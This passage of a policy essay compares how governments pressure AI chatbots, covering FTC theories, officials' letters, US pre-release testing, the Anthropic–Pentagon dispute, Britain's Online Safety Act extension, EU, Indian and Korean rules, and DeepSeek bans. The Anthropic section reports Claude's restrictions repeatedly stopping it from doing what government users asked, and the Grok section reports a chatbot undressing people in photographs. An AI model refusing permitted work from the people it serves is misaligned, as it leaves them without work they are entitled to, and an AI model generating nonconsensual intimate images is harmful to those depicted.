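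That answer works in some cases but not others. If a company advertised its chatbot as free of political tuning and had in fact tuned it, the FTC could punish the false advertisement without deciding what a neutral chatbot would say. If the company had made no such claim, the agency would have to decide what users expected and which answers departed from it, so officials would be judging the content. The privacy group EPIC (2026) adds that complying with consumer-protection law isn't deceptive and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The agency has overreached before. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary food to children, and Congress responded by cutting back its powers (Techdirt, *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, 2026).

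This theory is closer to China's system than the purchasing rules are in one respect, because it covers any company that offers a chatbot to the public. But it requires no approval before release, and a company can challenge the agency in court. It also doesn't name a forbidden viewpoint, although its examples, like those in the "woke AI" order, are left-leaning.

The race is also part of the official justification. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the final policy would serve Trump's "goal of expanding America's global dominance in artificial intelligence". But it is hard to see how investigating American developers over their training choices would help them beat Chinese ones. A writer for Tech Policy Press noticed the same mismatch, writing that a campaign to reduce AI regulation had produced "a fairly aggressive theory of regulating AI models". The FTC had also pursued the underlying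 complaint, about progressive bias, outside AI. In June 2025 it let two advertising groups, Omnicom and Interpublic, merge only on condition that they not agree with others to keep advertisements away from publishers because of their politics. The theory about AI models came through an order against state laws. The race probably explains why that order existed, but the quarrel over progressive bias explains the theory.

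### Letters about chatbots' answers

Officials can use existing law to challenge a particular answer. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI after a conservative group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism and three put Trump last. Bailey suggested that the rankings might break Missouri's consumer-protection law and asked for internal records on how the companies select or suppress material. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot had apparently declined to rank anyone.

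A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is an opinion, so it can't be accurate in the way a date or a vote count can. Bailey's letter is therefore a clearer case of official pressure on political speech than anything in the FTC's proposal. Missouri had earlier sued the Biden administration for pressing social media companies to remove posts.

Members of Congress have written similar letters with different complaints. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked sixteen technology companies for their communications with the Biden administration, to find out whether it had pushed them to censor AI products. That October Senator Marsha Blackburn told Google that its Gemma model had invented a sexual assault allegation against her, and she demanded that the company shut the model down until Google could control it. Within days Google withdrew Gemma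 from AI Studio, its website for developers, though developers could still get the model by other means. Any citizen could make Blackburn's complaint, because a false accusation of a crime can be defamation whoever publishes it.

A company may quickly change its chatbot's answers after officials complain. In August 2024, for example, election officials from five states wrote to Musk because Grok had given users wrong deadlines for getting candidates onto the ballot. Later that month Grok began directing people with election questions to Vote.gov, a government website. Few people would object to this correction, but a company could respond just as easily to a complaint about its chatbot's opinions.

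A company doesn't have to comply with a letter, but an attorney general can follow it with a formal demand for documents, and a congressional committee can issue a subpoena, which a company can't safely ignore. Courts set some limits on this pressure. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies to punish or suppress views they dislike. The next year, a federal appeals court in Washington kept in place an order stopping Texas's attorney general from demanding the records of Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, because the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting. But these rulings help only if someone sues, and a company can end a complaint much more cheaply by editing the system prompt.

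China plays little part in this. The officials were defending a president, a senator's reputation or an election, and each would have had the same complaint even if no Chinese company made AI. There will probably be more such complaints. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight after the Democrats' victory in November, and advises AI companies to review their past dealings with government and prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. Jordan's successor can ask what companies agreed with Trump's officials, as Jordan did about Biden's.

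### Security tests before release

In spring 2026, reports that new models could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale alarmed the White House. Trump planned to sign an order on government testing, but his staff withdrew the text after technology executives had already gathered for the ceremony (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order*, 2026). On 2 June he signed a revised version, which asked developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release, down from 90 in an earlier plan.

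The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had to produce a voluntary programme for examining powerful models, and a classified set of tests to decide which models qualify, within 60 days (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Developers can also work with the agencies to choose "trusted partners", who receive a model before the public does and use it to protect important computer systems (Roll Call, 2026).

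The White House reportedly finished the framework at the start of August and briefed companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It has not published the text and reportedly never will. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the framework covers only closed models, which users can access only through the developer. It excludes open models, including Chinese ones, however capable they are.

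The order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model, and developers may decline to take part. A legal commentary on Mondaq warns that participation may still become close to mandatory, since a company that refuses risks bad publicity and attention from national security officials. A Chinese company, by contrast, can't launch a public chatbot until officials have accepted its filing. Hogue-Spears, a commentator quoted in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, makes this comparison and argues that the American scheme is voluntary because no statute allows the president to make it compulsory.

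The government has also kept models from customers in other ways. Lau and colleagues mention a Commerce Department directive that forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Five Democratic senators cited the directive in a letter asking the administration to explain its approach, and said that its recent actions "raised serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect". An order to withdraw a product is far more coercive than a request to test it, and any company deciding whether to volunteer for the tests will know about the directive.

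Protect Democracy, a group that campaigns against abuses of presidential power, sued on 1 September for the framework's text, the list of participating companies and the legal basis. The group calls the framework a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). Writing for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues that the executive branch is now choosing which companies may release their products and which customers get them. The arrangement for trusted partners partly supports the claim about customers. No one has shown that the framework lets the executive branch choose which companies may release products, although the withdrawal of the two Anthropic models makes that claim more plausible.

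No known part of the tests involves political content. The framework deals with hacking ability, and the government's existing voluntary tests concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Chinese officials, by contrast, test chatbots with questions about Xi Jinping. The main worry about the American tests is secrecy. If officials added a question about ideology to a classified test, the public would have no way of finding out, and a company hoping for a quick release would have little reason to disclose it.

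Competition with China does not explain the tests well either. The existing testing programme began under Biden, and criminals, like foreign governments, can use a model that breaks into computers. A scheme that exempts downloadable Chinese models would also be poorly suited to containing China.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government's harshest action against an AI company came from a contract negotiation. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The dispute was about these uses and had nothing to do with Claude's answers on political questions.

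Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth announced that he would exclude the company, and on 3 March he formally declared it a supply chain risk, which keeps the military and its contractors from using Claude in military work.

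Two courts heard the case because Hegseth relied on two separate laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on all but one of its claims. She found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation resting on an "empty invocation of national security", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports. Challenges under the second law, passed in 2018 to protect government computer systems, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September. The Pentagon can therefore still keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, despite losing in San Francisco. Anthropic disagreed with the appeals court's decision and was considering further review, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

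Both courts accepted that Anthropic's campaigning for limits on AI is protected speech, but they disagreed about whether it was the reason for the punishment. Judge Gregory Katsas, whose opinion Reason quotes at length, noted that Anthropic had argued for restrictions since its founding and the Pentagon gave it a large contract anyway. In January 2026 Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons in democracies, and officials kept negotiating. They acted only when he rejected the contract term. On this reading, the refusal was a business decision, like a supplier's refusal to accept a delivery date, and the First Amendment doesn't oblige the Pentagon to keep buying.

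The case for retaliation rests partly on Hegseth's announcement of the exclusion, in which he attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric," "virtue-signaling," and "Silicon Valley ideology." Katsas replied that Hegseth also complained about the missing contract term in the same post. The size of the penalty is stronger evidence. If the Pentagon only disliked the terms, it could have dropped the contract and bought from someone else. Instead it used a power meant for saboteurs and spies, and also applied it to other companies' use of Claude.

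The majority concluded that the risk was real. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. A commander who depends on a tool wants to know that it won't refuse in the middle of a task, and a contractor's systems could fail in the same way.

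Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general views didn't provoke the Pentagon, since those views were old and well known. It is weaker evidence about the last week, because Amodei refused the term and publicised his refusal at the same time, so the dates can't separate the effects of the two. The appeals court also settled the free-speech question less firmly than the 2–1 result suggests, because the dissenter, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, never reached it. She would have struck down the designation because she thought the 2018 law covered only "nefarious actors" who use deception.

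Henderson's objection matters more for what models may say. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Henderson warned that any contractor able to enforce limits on its product would then count as a risk if the Pentagon thought the limits unreasonable. By the same reasoning, if a company's model refused to write false news stories for an influence campaign abroad, the Pentagon might call that a supply chain risk too. The company could still sell the model to the public with its refusals intact, but it would lose every customer that needed the model for military contracts.

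Competition is a more plausible cause of this dispute than of most other pressure on American developers. The demand for "any lawful use" terms came from the AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026, which aimed to make the United States dominant in military AI and described moving too slowly as a greater risk than using imperfectly aligned models. But commanders have long disliked suppliers telling them how to use equipment, and the quarrel over the operation abroad could have happened without competition from China. The strategy also told officials to develop tests of "model objectivity" for use in purchasing, so the Pentagon does want some control over how models answer political questions, although its dispute with Anthropic was not about that.

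## Regulators' powers over what chatbots say

American officials who dislike a chatbot's answers mostly have to use powers that Congress created for other purposes, such as protecting consumers. Britain has a *speech regulator*, a public body with legal power over what media or online services carry. This regulator, Ofcom, already oversaw broadcasting when the Online Safety Act 2023 also put it in charge of social media and search engines. In 2026 Parliament let ministers extend that law to almost any AI service that people in Britain can use. Such an extension would create a broad *content control*, a rule that requires a service to remove, block, label or refuse to produce certain material.

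### How the Online Safety Act works

Each company has to assess how British users might come across illegal content on its service, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove such content quickly once it knows about it. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also keep them away from some lawful material, including pornography and posts that encourage suicide or eating disorders. Ofcom doesn't rule on individual posts, but it publishes codes of practice with measures that satisfy these duties. A company may choose other measures if they work.

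Sir Jeremy Wright, a minister when the government published its first plan for the law in 2019, explained this design to a House of Lords committee in November 2026. He thought a fixed list of dos and don'ts would have gone out of date almost as soon as officials finished it (Communications and Digital Committee, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025 and those to protect children that July. In *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, Woodhouse (2026) expects the whole law to be working by mid-2027.

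If Ofcom suspects a breach, it can demand documents, and the company must answer accurately and on time. Ofcom then issues a provisional decision, considers the company's reply and makes a final decision. The largest fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order advertisers and payment firms to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it.

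### Why standalone chatbots fell outside it

A *standalone chatbot* talks only with its user and doesn't share content between users or search the web. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three features that bring a chatbot under the Act: users can share material with one another through it, it searches several websites or databases, or it can generate pornography. A chatbot with none of these features is outside the Act, whatever it tells its user.

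Other chatbots are only partly covered. Rei-Anderson (2026) points out in *Grokking the Online Safety Act* that ChatGPT and Claude can search the web, but that the duties on search services cover only what the search finds, not what the model writes by itself. The Act may cover even less than that, because it defines search results as a response to a user's search request, and chatbots often search without being asked.

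Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks Grok for a picture of her undressed. If he asks the Grok account on the social network X and it posts the picture as a public reply, other users can see it and X has a duty to deal with it. If he asks the separate Grok app and saves the picture to his phone, neither X nor the app's owner has broken the Act's rules on illegal content. The man may have committed a crime, because creating such an image has been an offence since 6 February 2026, but Ofcom regulates companies and can't prosecute him.

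The gap exists because ministers designed the Act to limit how illegal material spreads between people, and Parliament passed it less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, without rethinking that design. Rei-Anderson therefore doubts that "loophole" is the right word. On this view, simply adding chatbots to the Act would give companies duties about "disseminating" content that was never disseminated. That is a good reason to write new duties, but not to leave the gap open.

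### Grok

In late December 2025, users of X found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. AI Forensics, a research group, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok over eight days. Computer Weekly reports that 53 per cent of the images the group examined showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those showed people presenting as women. Some of the reported images showed children.

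Ofcom contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January X had announced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people, which Ofcom (2026) welcomed. The investigation may have prompted the change, but so may public anger or the temporary blocks that Indonesia and Malaysia had placed on Grok the weekend before.

On 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the same kind of images when they came from the standalone Grok service. It could look only at whether Musk's company xAI checked the age of people who used Grok to get pornography.

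Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that accounts that hadn't proved their age could still see some pornography on X until the company fixed the problem. Ofcom then set aside the questions about children and concentrated on illegal content. In the autumn, nine months after opening the case, it had not reached even a provisional decision.

### What Parliament passed

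On 16 February Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content, according to DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026). Two weeks later the government added a clause to its Crime and Policing Bill, which had already passed the House of Commons and was nearly through the Lords.

Many peers thought the clause did too little. Baroness Kidron, a campaigner for children's online safety, told them about Sewell Setzer, an American boy who killed himself after a long relationship with a chatbot. She also cited tests in which eight of ten chatbots helped plan shootings. Her amendment, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), proposed up to five years in prison for supplying a chatbot that produced language promoting terrorism or violence, or any content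 that "threatens national security" or encourages activity that threatens public safety.

On 18 March the House of Lords approved amendments making it a crime to supply chatbots that produce certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The wording of the offence was about as vague as China's ban on content that undermines social stability, and it didn't require the supplier to have intended harm. The government preferred regulation to prosecution, and the bill that became law on 29 April kept that approach.

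The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets a minister use regulations to amend any part of the Online Safety Act, except its definition of harm, to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate serious offences. It defines an AI service as any internet service that can generate AI content, even if it mostly does something else. Ministers can include foreign companies, exempt whole classes of service and give Ofcom matching powers to investigate and fine. Both Houses must approve the regulations, and ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026.

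The same Act made it a crime to make or supply "nudification tools", which turn ordinary photographs into naked ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to take down intimate images shared without consent, as Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* explains. A second law, on children's welfare and schools, lets ministers restrict children's access to any internet service they name, which could include chatbots. DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2026) notes that the law leaves the services, restrictions and age limits to be decided later.

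### The December consultation

On 8 December 2026 the UK government asked the public how it should use its new power over AI services. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) stresses that the consultation did not ask whether the government should use that power. The proposal would create a new category of AI services under Ofcom, covering chatbots, generators of images, video and audio, and tools that act on a user's behalf.

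Providers would have to work out how their service might generate illegal material and make that less likely, or face the same maximum fines as social media companies. They would not have to submit a model for approval. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). On the day of that announcement, the government also launched an AI content labelling taskforce, which can only make recommendations.

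### What "illegal content" covers

Section 59 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* defines illegal content as content that amounts to a criminal offence. This is much wider than the images of abuse that ministers mostly talk about. It includes words as well as pictures, and can include material from "a bot or other automated tool".

Companies must guard in advance against "priority" offences. Besides terrorism and child abuse, these include offences listed in Schedule 7 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, such as threats to kill, fraud, selling drugs and weapons, helping people enter the country illegally, stirring up hatred, and interference by foreign states. In January 2026 the government added encouraging self-harm and sending unwanted sexual images. Companies must also remove content that amounts to most other offences against individuals once they know about it. Since 2024 these offences have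 included sending a message the sender knows to be false, intending to cause more than trivial psychological or physical harm.

Some of these offences can apply to political speech. In October 2024 a court jailed Lucy Connolly, a childminder, for 31 months after she pleaded guilty to stirring up racial hatred with an online post about setting fire to hotels that housed asylum seekers. Critics are therefore right that the power extends beyond images of abuse to speech about asylum, one of the most disputed subjects in British politics.

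It's less clear how much of this would apply to a private conversation. Connolly's offence requires publishing or distributing material, and a chatbot that answers one person hasn't obviously published anything. Intention is also a problem, because under the 2023 Act a company judging automated content has to consider the state of mind of whoever controls the bot, which could mean the user who typed the request or the company that trained the model. But the new power also covers AI services that "facilitate" priority offences. A chatbot might do that by writing an inflammatory post for a user who plans to publish it, even if the answer itself is lawful.

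None of the offences on the list bans criticism of the government. A British chatbot may call the prime minister a liar, argue for abolishing the monarchy or explain the case for much lower immigration. China would keep a chatbot off the market if it gave equivalent answers about Xi Jinping and the Communist Party.

### Objections and replies

Companies may block far more than the law requires. Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations and 100 of them contain something illegal. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the illegal conversations and stops 1 per cent of the lawful ones would block 95 illegal conversations and about 10,000 lawful ones. A better filter would make fewer mistakes, but a company that could lose a tenth of its revenue will probably block many lawful conversations to avoid one serious failure.

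Rei-Anderson worries about privacy, because a company might read individual conversations to show that it is following the rules. A website that hosts thousands of downloadable models might also have to test each one. These fears have some basis in what Ofcom already recommends for social media. Murray (2026), in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice*, told Parliament in November 2026 that new codes would advise some services to use automatic detection for previously unknown images of child abuse. The government could address the concern about small developers through exemptions, which the new power allows, but it has not yet said how far chatbot companies would have to monitor private conversations.

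The constitutional objection is to ministers making the rules. England and Fox (2026), in *Last-minute powers and limited scrutiny*, a briefing from the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, warn that MPs and peers can accept or reject the regulations but not amend them. They think ministers could use the power to create new crimes, and that a future government might use it in ways nobody discussed in 2026. Lorna Woods, a law professor who helped design the original Act, told Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, that the change amounted to introducing about a third of the Act again.

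When the government proposed the power on 2 March, its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) called it "appropriately constrained and predictable", because ministers can use it only to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content and from the use of AI services for serious offences. That limit means a minister couldn't use it to forbid lawful criticism of the government, but could use it to order very intrusive checks for unlawful speech. Courts offer some protection because, although they can't strike down an Act of Parliament, they can strike down regulations that go beyond the power Parliament granted or that breach human rights law.

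Ofcom has mostly shown restraint. In its February statement, it said that it could use only the powers Parliament gave it and that, because of the effect on freedom of expression, it would not routinely ask courts to block sites. The law also requires companies to consider users' free speech when they choose safety measures.

Many people in Westminster think Ofcom is too timid. Wright told the Lords committee that the Act allows more action than the regulator is willing to take. Damian Collins, a former minister for the bill, complained that Ofcom denies that platforms must search for illegal content, although he believes Parliament intended them to. The committee's chair cited Ofcom's own finding that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the rules to protect them took effect. For now, domestic disappointment with Ofcom is creating political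 pressure for more control.

### Britain's reasons

In its memorandum, the government justifies the chatbot power by the gap in the law and the speed of technical change, and mentions no rival state. Ministers talk about children, victims and crime. They came closest to the language of competition in September 2026, when Lisa Nandy, the responsible cabinet minister, announced plans to stop children sharing nude images. According to Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026), she said the measures would make Britain "a world leader in online safety". She was describing a contest to regulate first, and did not mention China as an opponent.

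A scandal over an American chatbot led to the power, and it would have been just as bad if no Chinese company made AI. The other causes were domestic. A former Ofcom official told Yan that the Labour government was "under a huge amount of pressure" to deliver before local elections. Chatbots have also become part of family life, and Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use them more than adults do. The basic plan for the Act dates from 2019, so Britain would almost certainly have regulated online content without an AI race, and would probably have extended the rules to chatbots after the first big scandal.

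Rivalry between states did influence one offence on the list. Parliament created the crime of foreign interference in 2023 because it feared spying and covert influence by states such as Russia and China. HSF Kramer's *What is illegal content and what are the key duties* (2024) lists disinformation campaigns by foreign states as content that companies must deal with. But Parliament's fear concerns what hostile governments say to British voters, and would exist even if Britain had no interest in building AI.

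### The European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 2024 and works much like the British law. Each member state decides most of what counts as illegal content there. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act against platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. These platforms must also reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections and public debate, a duty that can affect lawful speech. The Commission opened its own investigation into Grok on 26 January 2026.

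European officials have also objected to chatbots' political answers. In July 2025 Grok insulted several Polish politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk, and Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission. He argued that freedom of speech belongs to people, not artificial intelligence. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, so Paris prosecutors began examining Grok that November after it repeated a Holocaust denier's claim about the gas chambers at Auschwitz.

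The Dutch data protection authority took a milder approach before the election of October 2025. It tested four chatbots with the views of imaginary voters, found they recommended one of the same two parties more than half the time, and advised people not to use chatbots for voting advice. Of the three officials, Gawkowski came closest to Chinese practice, since he wanted a penalty for insults to politicians. But he could only complain to the Commission, which would have to find a breach of the law and defend any fine in court.

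Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has also banned "nudification" apps and AI systems that generate images of child sexual abuse. Companies that break one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Competition contributed to the new ban indirectly, by prompting the amendment that contained it. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 to make the AI Act cheaper for European companies, and the amendment also delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Legislators added the ban to it in response to the Grok scandal.

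The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "the AI race is far from over", but she was announcing a €200 billion investment plan. The Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act in 2020 and the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### India

India has come closer than Britain or the EU to requiring prior approval. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies as fascist, and a minister accused Google of breaking the law. Google then restricted what Gemini would say about Modi for much of the year, according to *People want AI regulation — but they don't trust the regulators*, an article published by the American free-speech group FIRE.

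On 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election, India's technology ministry advised companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told them not to let their models threaten the integrity of the election. Investors and founders protested that the rule would cripple Indian start-ups, and the ministry dropped the demand for permission two weeks later. The advisory was a response to an embarrassing chatbot answer and the approaching vote, and one argument against it was that India would fall behind in AI.

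The rules India finally adopted are narrower in subject. They took effect on 20 February 2026 and cover realistic synthetic audio, images and video, but not a chatbot's ordinary text. Services that create such material must label it clearly and add hidden markers that identify its source. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer. The government's first draft would have made the label fill a tenth of the picture, but the final rules require only that it be prominent.

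Platforms must also remove unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or the government, down from 36 hours, and intimate images within two hours of a complaint. Three hours is too little time for a lawyer, let alone a judge, to examine a disputed political video, and a platform that misses the deadline can lose its legal protection for everything its users post. Ministers cited fraud, fake intimate images and threats to public order as reasons for the rules. A forged video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna had set off the national debate in November 2023, long before the Grok scandal.

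Indian courts sometimes overturn such rules. In September 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down a 2023 rule that would have let a government unit label news about the government's own work as false. But a year later the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to an online portal through which officials send removal orders.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has the most direct connection to the AI race. Its stated purposes include strengthening national competitiveness, and the science ministry promoted it as a step towards making the country one of the world's top three AI powers. But its requirements for AI output are modest, and it contains no rule about political opinions. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI and label what it produces, especially realistic fakes. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000,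 and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

A different law, which has little to do with AI, could do more to restrict what people publish. On 24 December 2025 the National Assembly amended the law on communications networks to punish "false or manipulated" information. Courts can award damages of up to five times the loss against large news outlets and online channels that spread it deliberately. The media regulator can also impose fines of up to 1 billion won on those that keep repeating claims a court has found false. The amendment was due to take effect in July 2026.

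South Korea's law applies to false claims whether a person or a model wrote them. Journalists' groups fear that politicians and large companies will use lawsuits to silence reporters, while supporters point out that a court has to decide what is false and that satire is exempt. The ruling Democratic Party blamed online conspiracy theories for much of the country's political division after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024. Yoon had justified the decree partly with unproven claims of election fraud. China was the supposed culprit in some of those claims, but the government was trying to stop such stories, not to catch up with Chinese AI.

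South Korea's strictest rule on AI content is aimed at elections. Since January 2024, it has been a crime to campaign with realistic AI fakes in the 90 days before a vote, even if they are labeled. The rule applies equally to all candidates, but it also bans obvious parody if the picture looks real.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Names viewpoints? | Prior approval? | Main penalty | Can courts overturn it? |
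|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Online Safety Act, with planned extension | Online services used in Britain | No, but covers hatred and terrorism | No | Up to 10% of revenue | Regulations and fines, but not the Act itself |
| EU Digital Services Act | Online platforms and search engines, with extra duties for the largest | No, but national laws may | No | Up to 6% of turnover | Yes |
| EU ban on nudification apps | Companies that sell or use such systems | No | No | Up to 7% of turnover | Yes |
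| Indian rules on synthetic media | Platforms and services that create such media | No, but officials can order removal | No, after a brief attempt in 2024 | Loss of legal protection | Yes |
| South Korean AI Basic Act | AI companies | No | No | About $20,000 | Yes |
| South Korean law on false information | Large outlets and channels | No | No | Fivefold damages, fines | Yes |

### Support for limits without a race

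Politicians in these countries are responding to opinions that many voters already hold. The Future of Free Speech surveyed 33 countries on whether people should be able to use AI to create controversial content. FIRE reports that in every country fewer than half supported letting AI generate material that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag. Support for letting it produce fake videos of politicians did not exceed 38 per cent in any country.

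The survey covers countries with very different positions in AI, and most have no realistic chance of winning an AI race, so competition is unlikely to explain these opinions. But people who dislike an AI-generated insult to the flag don't necessarily want a law against it, since they may expect the company to refuse to generate it.

Americans are similarly divided about regulation, but a larger share worry that the government might abuse it. In a 2023 Pew survey, 55 per cent supported government restrictions on false information online even if they limited free expression. In FIRE's own poll in May 2025, 47 per cent chose free speech in politics over protection from misinformation, while 41 per cent chose protection. In the same poll, 69 per cent were at least moderately concerned that the government might use AI rules to silence criticism of elected officials. Both polls asked people to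 choose between two principles, so slightly different wording could have changed the results considerably.

Taiwan has the most to fear from China. If people who feel threatened by a rival want more control over information, as research on territorial disputes suggests, Taiwanese respondents should have been among the keenest on regulation. But Taiwan was the only one of the 33 countries surveyed where the most popular option was not for governments and technology companies to regulate AI content together. Its people may have preferred one regulator to two, but the result does not support the idea that fear of China makes a public want its own state to decide what AI can say.

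## Bans on Chinese AI and state-backed national models

Taiwan's government was among the first to restrict a Chinese chatbot, though the Taiwanese public may be wary of letting the state decide what AI can say. On 31 January 2025, eleven days after the release of DeepSeek-R1, the digital ministry told government agencies not to use DeepSeek. Italy had acted the day before, and Australia, South Korea and several American states followed within three weeks. The link to China is more explicit in these measures than in Britain's chatbot rules or America's purchasing terms, so if AI competition is changing what people can read, the effect should be easiest to see here.

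Newspapers use the word "ban" for several different measures. A government can keep a chatbot off its own devices, remove it from app stores or the whole market, or require its own suppliers to avoid it. Only removal from the whole market stops ordinary people from using the chatbot.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Official reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's data protection authority | Barred DeepSeek from handling Italian users' data | Privacy |
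| 31 January 2025 | Taiwan's digital ministry | Told agencies not to use it | Leaks of data to China |
| 31 January to 11 February 2025 | Texas, New York, Virginia | Banned it from state devices | Data collection; New York also cited censorship |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia | Removed it from government systems | Security |
| 15 February 2025 | South Korea's privacy commission | Had new downloads suspended until 28 April | Privacy |
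| December 2025 | US Congress | Barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using it | Foreign control |
| July 2026 | US Department of Homeland Security | Removed it from civilian agencies | Data, security |

### Government devices and government suppliers

Stephanie Foster, who issued Australia's direction, said DeepSeek posed "an unacceptable level of security risk", according to HRCareer's *DeepSeek sees government bans*. The direction also mentions possible foreign government influence. Little of this was specific to AI. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists an April 2023 direction restricting TikTok on government devices, and another, issued seventeen days after the DeepSeek direction, banning the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company.

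The American states went slightly further. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes a governor's order that forbids anyone to use DeepSeek over the state's wireless networks. The ban covers visitors on their own phones, though they could switch to mobile data.

The federal order of 2026 is the broadest of the device bans. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove the ones they have, along with other companies' products that use DeepSeek's models. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the department's reasons: the company's servers are in China, Chinese law gives intelligence agencies wide access to private companies, and the models "may contain malware". The reasons do not include propaganda. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception.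 The order is dated 24 July but was not made public until 19 October, so if the 60 days ran from July, they ended almost four weeks before the order became public.

Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, points out that several of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too, since every chatbot takes in what the user types. The location of the servers is a real difference. According to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising technology.

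The legal power behind the order isn't limited to Chinese suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a council of officials reviews a supplier and recommends exclusion, and that homeland security, defence or intelligence chiefs then decide for their own agencies. Suppliers have few ways to challenge the result. The Pentagon used another section of the same 2018 act to exclude Anthropic, so an American laboratory and its Chinese competitor have both lost government customers under it.

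Section 1532 of Congress's defence act for 2026 had already barred the military from using AI from DeepSeek, from its parent High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*). Contractors may not use such systems either, although the defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for example for scientific research (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). The law firm Freshfields warns that suppliers must now check the origins and ownership of any AI they use.

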